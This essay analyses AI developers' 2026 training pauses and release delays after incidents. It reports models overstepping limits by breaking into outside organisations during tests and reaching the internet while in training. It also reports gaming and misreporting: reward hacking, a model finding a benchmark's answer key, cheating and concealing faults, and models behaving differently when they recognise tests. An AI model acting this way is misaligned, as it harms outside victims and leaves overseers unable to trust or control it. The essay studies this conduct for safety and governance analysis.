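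OpenAI halted research use of its frontier models wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It restored limited access fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

Twenty-three days after that run restarted, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had the highest priority, staff took much longer than the rule allowed. Guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September made the pause automatic when nobody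 responds in time.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and in some cases reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no escape route that agents could trivially use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

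These results suggest that the August overhaul left gaps, and the September search may have missed some too. A company can estimate how many by having two teams search independently. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to find, but the company could still decide beforehand how many unfound flaws it would accept.

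In a separate external pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

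### Anthropic's quieter stoppages

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. KTVU reports that staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. For most evaluations, Anthropic had previously reviewed only a sample of the transcripts. If each intrusion happened in a single run, a random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one.

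Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had restarted the evaluations and most of the training by 31 August, when it described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some environments still needed manual review.

In the same post, Anthropic disclosed two stoppages from earlier in the year that had not followed a break-in. In February, staff noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without completing its task. The model had begun writing notes to a reviewer, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that had not learned the habit. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly because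 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

Anthropic later tested the effect of such environments by training a model on 80 that allowed cheating, then placing it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. Companies rarely have such evidence about a danger they may have avoided. But the experiment used a concentrated set of faulty environments, and most environments in ordinary training were sound, so it can't show that Anthropic would have had a comparable incident without the freeze.

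On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if Anthropic was still not satisfied. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI in research on future models.

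### Incidents that took months to surface

Companies could stop their own work within hours or days but were often much slower to tell outsiders what had happened. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities. KTVU reports that Google disclosed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired about them.

In June an OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes the model as experimental. OpenAI reported the access to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. That interval includes the time OpenAI took to notice the access and any time it waited afterwards. By late October, during a wider review of its models' activity, OpenAI had told more than 100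 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

A few employees can stop a training run, whereas telling a victim may lead to lawsuits and attention from regulators. Late disclosure is also a safety problem, because other developers can't learn from an incident they haven't heard about. Anthropic discovered its intrusions only because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. If Google knew about its own incident in May and had said so, Anthropic and OpenAI might have checked their test environments before July.

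### Whether incidents counted for more than tests

Three of the nine decisions in the table followed an intrusion or an escape, and five followed test results, monitoring or a general judgement about safety. The ninth, Meta's delay of a Muse model, is harder to classify. On 5 August Meta disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company during an outside firm's test. In September Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The break-in may have contributed to the delay.

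Developers changed plans more often without an incident than after one, but OpenAI's halts after incidents were broader. Test results for Astra and GPT-6.1 led OpenAI mainly to limit those models, while the escape in September led it to stop work on its most capable models as a group. This difference could be reasonable, because a test result usually concerns one model, while an escape reveals a weakness in containment that other models might also exploit.

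The causes also overlap. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down in August, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributed. Amodei also gave more than one reason for his September call for a slower pace. The first in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer, rather than an incident.

Incidents revealed dangers that planning had missed. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Staff strengthened the areas where they expected trouble, but the intrusions happened elsewhere. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside organisations.

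Even so, the public record probably exaggerates how much incidents matter relative to tests. Victims can report a break-in, but outsiders learn about a decision based on internal tests only if the company publishes it. Anthropic described its February and April stoppages in detail only after the summer's incidents had made training environments a public concern.

### Partial measures and cancellations

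None of the nine decisions permanently ended a line of development. OpenAI came closest with GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this improvement against unauthorised behaviour. News reports described the model as delayed, shelved or scrapped. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days later, promoted for complex professional work such as financial modelling, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

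Partial measures require giving up less than cancellation does, so they need less evidence, but their value also depends on *e*, the share of the risk they remove. What the agents found in September gave OpenAI reason to lower its estimate of *e* for its August security work.

Restricting a model's release does not reduce the risk that it causes harm during training or testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. Withholding them from customers would not have prevented either incident. This matters because some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now think certain unreleased models may never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises an Axios report with more than two dozen sources, describes discussions about keeping future models inside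 the laboratories or halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had adopted either option for its whole next generation of models. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk.

People who expect the largest dangers to take many years to solve see little value in a delay of six weeks. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would probably require an international agreement to slow down for years. He wants developers to pause research now while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that advanced AI could not be built safely.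 Like DuPont's promise about CFCs, that commitment depends on what evidence the company would accept.

### Publicity, liability and timing

A company can benefit from appearing cautious. Anthropic withheld an earlier model from the public, and Heidy Khlaaf said this served the company's "safety first" image while making its claims harder for independent experts to check. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Another commentator, Ajder, thought the claims appeared substantial and did not think the decision was for show.

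The pretraining delay raises the same suspicion. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days before Amodei's announcement, and they rose 15.9% the day he made it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date, can't observe when training begins, and must rely on Anthropic to decide when its safeguards are ready.

The same critic supplies evidence that the delay was real. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed, as a risk to its business, that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the company probably did change its schedule. The delay is a weak explanation for the rise in the share price on 30 November, because investors already knew about it and funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares that day.

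OpenAI announced its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 the day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting with AI executives. Restraint would have looked good at the White House, but it meant giving up a product launch planned for October. A simpler explanation is that a model that ignores limits and misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back even if nobody had been worried about catastrophe. Anthropic had similar commercial interests, since a model that learns to cheat in training is less useful to its customers, and stronger security against model theft protects its most valuable property.

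Legal exposure could explain the halts that followed break-ins. Another intrusion after the Hugging Face incident would have been hard to defend in court or before Congress, where lawmakers were already seeking new controls. Rep. Lieu's office was promoting one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI therefore had good reasons to pause even if it cared only about its own interests.

In most of these decisions, safety and self-interest favoured the same action. We can therefore learn little from them about what a developer would do if evidence of a serious danger appeared when stopping would be very expensive and no outsider knew. The pretraining delay is the closest to such a test because no incident forced it. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic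 released updates of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its current products, and most of the harm to the company will come later.

### What company accounts leave out

The best outside evidence about the Hugging Face incident has limits that OpenAI helped to set. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Greenblatt adds that OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators could therefore give an independent account of that week but could not independently establish whether similar behaviour had occurred earlier.

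METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address that cause. This could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI ended its two-week pause before the investigators had published even their brief report on 26 August, and it restarted its largest run two days after publication. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but its timetable left outsiders little time to test the remedies first.

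Outsiders usually learn that a company dismissed a warning only if the company discloses it. In a rare disclosure of this kind, Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had sometimes rejected its monitors' alerts about training environments as false positives, which left faulty environments in use too long.

The cases that developers publish overrepresent warnings they acted on, whereas histories of disasters overrepresent warnings that people wrongly ignored. Suppose one company acts on 10 of every 100 serious internal warnings and another acts on 80. If each publishes eight cases in which it responded, their public records look the same. A developer could reveal the difference by reporting how many serious warnings it received, how many it dismissed, and how many of the dismissed warnings later proved correct. An outside auditor would have to check these counts, because the developer also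 decides which warnings to call serious.

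## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

People on both sides of the debate about AI appeal to older technologies. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI website by a former spacecraft test engineer, likens the race to train new models to the pressure to launch Challenger. It adds that AI developers don't fully understand the systems they run, just as NASA didn't fully understand its seals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. It also collects critics' objections that AI is a general technology and not a weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private companies build AI, and that experts disagree about the danger.

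Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful despite such differences, because it can supply concepts or show what not to do. Hatz is right about concepts, since "burden of proof" means the same thing whether the plan is a launch or a training run, but is less convincing about what not to do. NASA went wrong when its contractor's managers accepted that they had to prove a launch unsafe. To conclude that an AI company would go wrong in the same way, one has to show that it shares whatever made this a mistake at NASA.

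### Claims about one model and claims about AI

Whether the comparison holds depends on the warning. Testers can check a claim such as "This model can find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser" within days, as OpenAI did with Astra. "Advanced AI could wipe out humanity" concerns systems that nobody has built. The browser claim resembles Boisjoly's claim about cold O-rings, while the closest match for the extinction claim is nuclear winter.

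Even a well-tested claim about one model differs from the O-ring case, in which hot gas could escape through a stiff seal without anyone choosing to release it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that demonstrating an ability does little to establish when a system will use it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its surroundings allow serious harm. The engineering cases therefore fit claims about what a model can do better than claims about what will happen.

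They also had weaker statistics than one might suppose. *Reflections on safety* recalls Richard Feynman's finding that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 and its engineers at 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before Challenger did little to settle who was right, because there was a 79% chance of such a run even if the engineers were. (The programme ended with two losses in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.) The seals were easier to judge because engineers could examine soot and erosion on flights that returned. There can be similar evidence about a single AI model, for example when monitors catch it breaking out of a test environment. But people don't agree on what the early signs of human extinction would be.

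Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts, that neither past events nor an accepted theory supports them, is strongest here. They also calculate how little a forecaster's record shows about the accuracy of her estimates of rare events, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). A forecaster might be perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule to distinguish her from a forecaster without that fault with 95% confidence. They therefore place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI.

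The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, places the burden of proof on the developers. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) invites companies that think the risk is acceptably low to put numbers on that belief so that others can criticise them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a number, the developers can't meet this demand either, and whichever side bears the burden loses. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also weakens their own conclusion that restrictions on AI development would increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected beneath their essay that this conclusion is as uncertain as the forecasts they reject.

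In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several ways of choosing and combining comparable events, and got starting probabilities for human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A measure worth taking at any probability above 1 in 20,000 passes at every starting point in that range, and a measure that needs 50% fails at all of them. For measures in between, the decision depends on which starting point one chooses, and nobody can check that choice. The lack of a base rate is therefore not a general reason to raise or lower the standard of proof.

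*Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares AI to the uncertain, cascading effects of a nuclear winter. It objects to equating AI with nuclear war because that encourages all-or-nothing thinking. Nuclear winter scientists remain divided too, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). But they can at least measure soot and rainfall separately and put them into a shared model of the atmosphere, whereas nobody has an equivalent model of how AI might escape human control.

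This limits what anyone can ask of developers now. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI companies with NASA, which allows at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew of a rocket. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit from flights alone, NASA would need about 800 in a row without a loss, so it has to rely on engineering knowledge of the parts. An AI company could adopt the same limit, but it would have no comparable way to show that it had met it.

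### Who holds the evidence

DuPont is the closest match for an AI developer with a safety framework, because it promised to stop making CFCs if there was good evidence against them and then judged that evidence itself. But outside scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's permission, while testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing and governance makes developers' safety claims hard to verify.

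Silence is less reassuring when the company controls what outsiders hear, which is a reason to act on weaker warnings. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and testers would detect the danger 90% of the time. If they always published what they found, hearing nothing would lower the probability of danger to about 2%. If only half of their findings reached the public, the probability would still be about 12%.

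AI developers face deadline pressure, as NASA did. Challenger is a better match than the swine flu programme because a company can postpone a release, whereas nobody could move the programme's deadline. A deadline justifies a higher standard of proof for risk claims only to the extent that missing it does real harm. Feynman observed that NASA altered its safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" to certify flights in time to keep to its schedule.

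In most of the historical cases, uncertainty also favoured the existing plan. The Pentagon's response to nuclear winter is the closest match for general warnings about AI, since AI development continues while people argue about the risk. The comparison is weaker for claims about a single model, because several developers add safeguards whenever they can't rule out a dangerous ability. That should make them quicker to act than the Pentagon was. But NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also, on paper, put the burden of proof on the operator, and Challenger still launched and Davis-Besse still ran past the inspection date.

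### Systems that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use, whereas an O-ring at a given temperature and pressure behaves the same way in a laboratory as on a launch pad. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of the questions that it was probably being tested. It then identified the test, found the answer key and used it.

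A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

Models also seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the tests.

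Some tests are harder to spot. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked models to sort records of their work into tests and real use. The models did little better than chance when the tests consisted of ordinary tasks, but they could pick out scenarios that the institute had staged to see whether a model would sabotage safety research. This is a problem because tests for the gravest misconduct usually have to be staged.

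Vishwarupe and colleagues work out which test results remain valid when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, the safe limit is 10%, and its rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests. The true rate is then 25%, so a model that passed comfortably is well over the limit, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. A finding that the model *can* do something dangerous is still valid, because the model did it. Test recognition therefore weakens evidence of safety much more than evidence of danger, which is a reason to set a lower standard of proof for warnings and a higher one for reassurance. Tests can also overstate danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in real work.

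None of the engineering cases involved anything that could deceive an inspector. The search for Iraqi weapons did, and it shows the danger of too much suspicion. Analysts who knew that Iraq had previously hidden weapons came to explain away almost any evidence that it had none. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol could seem to encourage the same mistake. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this. METR wrote that it might become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

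Invented figures show when that worry is reasonable.

| Kind of model | Probability before testing | Chance of a clean result | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well behaved | 30% | 90% | 71% |
| Openly faulty | 65% | 10% | 17% |
| Hides its faults | 5% | 95% | 12% |

A clean result mainly rules out open misbehaviour, so it makes good behaviour much more likely but also more than doubles the chance that the model is hiding its faults. METR's worry is therefore coherent, but an analyst who concluded from the same result that the model was *probably* hiding something would be repeating the mistake over Iraq. Running the test again would barely separate well-behaved models from deceptive ones, since both usually pass. METR thinks telling them apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.

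### One model, three measurements

METR also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted cheating attempts.

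| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

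If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 35 hours, its obligation could depend on the standard of proof. It could cite the estimate of 11.3 hours and carry on if it only had to act on proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but not if it had to rule out a crossing, because even the most favourable interval extends to 40 hours. The standard of proof matters more when the measurement is poor, which is a good reason to fix the scoring rule before the test, as METR had done.

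The right scoring rule also depends on the danger being assessed. A customer who wants the job done as asked can reasonably count cheating as failure, but someone worried about cyberattacks might count it as success, because breaking into a test's hidden files takes some of the same skills as a cyberattack.

The closest historical parallel to AI testing is the satellite ozone readings of 1987, which instrument drift might have distorted. But the ozone layer couldn't interfere with the satellite, whereas an AI system may be able to defeat a test by using the skill it measures.

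Even a sound measurement soon goes out of date. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a quarter of the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. Davis-Besse is the closest comparison. Cracks in a reactor's nozzles grow, so even after a clean inspection, engineers have to inspect again before new cracks could become dangerous. AI developers face the same problem but know much less about the rate of growth. A year-long study may reach a sound verdict on a model that the company has already replaced. Waiting for better evidence is therefore less useful than it was for TEPCO, whose tsunami estimate was as relevant in 2011 as in 2008. That favours acting earlier, though a warning can also go out of date if a later model no longer has the fault.

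### What a company can take back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off, much as regulators grounded the 737 MAX. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights (its internal parameters). CFCs are the best match for open weights, because DuPont could stop making them but couldn't recover what was already in the air. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because both involve "one-way doors". The main difference it names is how fast they spread, since fission needs rare materials while model weights spread cheaply.

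Suppose a harmless model is worth $500 million, while a dangerous one brings no benefit and does $1 billion of damage a month. If the company hosts the model and would notice the damage and withdraw it after one month, withholding it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 33%. If the company publishes the weights and the damage continues for 20 months until defences catch up, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. Because a hosted model can be withdrawn and published weights cannot, there is good reason to require more evidence of danger before withholding a hosted model than before withholding weights.

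Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* reaches a similar conclusion. The think tank says open models enable research and broaden access to powerful tools, but notes that others can retrain them to bypass their safeguards. It argues that developers should open a model only if there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks.

The argument for hosted models depends on noticing harm in time. Noticing it after a month is too late if a single user needs only a week to cause a disaster. Withholding a model also delays the danger for only a limited time if others publish similar ones. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Still, a year may be enough to repair much of the software that a dangerous model could attack.

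### Rivals who don't stop

Delay also does harm. If AI would speed up medical research, delaying it will make patients wait longer for treatments, and the standard of proof rises in proportion to what they lose. Swine flu is the closest match, because Americans would have died if the government had delayed vaccination and the pandemic had come.

Anthropic makes the more distinctive argument, that a careful company's pause may hand the lead to a less careful one. The table tests this argument with invented figures. The careful company's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives first, and its rival's has a 10% chance. A pause to improve safety cuts the risk from any system it covers by two-fifths.

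| Who pauses | Chance that the company is first | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 7.0% |
| The company, losing little ground | 50% | 6.5% |
| The company, losing more ground | 40% | 7.2% |
| Both | 60% | 4.2% |

Pausing alone reduces the risk as long as the company keeps at least a 43% chance of being first. Below that, it increases the risk, however strong the evidence of danger. Competition can therefore be a valid reason not to pause alone, but not a reason to reject a joint pause, which is the best choice in the table. The argument against pausing alone also depends on the rival being more dangerous. If both systems carried a 5% risk, pausing alone would help however far the company fell behind. If two companies each believe the other is more reckless, at least one is mistaken, but both will refuse to pause.

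*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* offers a counterexample to the fear that pausing means losing a race. NASA stopped to redesign its spacecraft after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, though the Soviet Union was racing it to the moon. The essay argues that NASA would not have landed there without the pause, while the Soviets cut corners and never landed. But this is a single case that people remember because it ended well, and a Soviet landing would have damaged American prestige, not safety.

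Nuclear strategy is the closer match, because American officials feared that restraint by one side would embolden the other. Several works in Hatz's review are relevant to escaping that position. Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, concluded that even strict secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind, so a leader can't count on having time for safety work at the end of the race. A model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can even increase the risk if it leads them to deploy immature systems sooner.

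The history of joint restraint is discouraging but not hopeless. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. A pause proposed by whoever leads in AI may look the same to everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from limits.

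Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Many of the researchers Hatz reviews doubt that inspectors could monitor software as they monitor uranium. Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms treaties, thinks the problem might be manageable if governments tracked the advanced chips that AI training requires and began developing verification methods well before they needed them.
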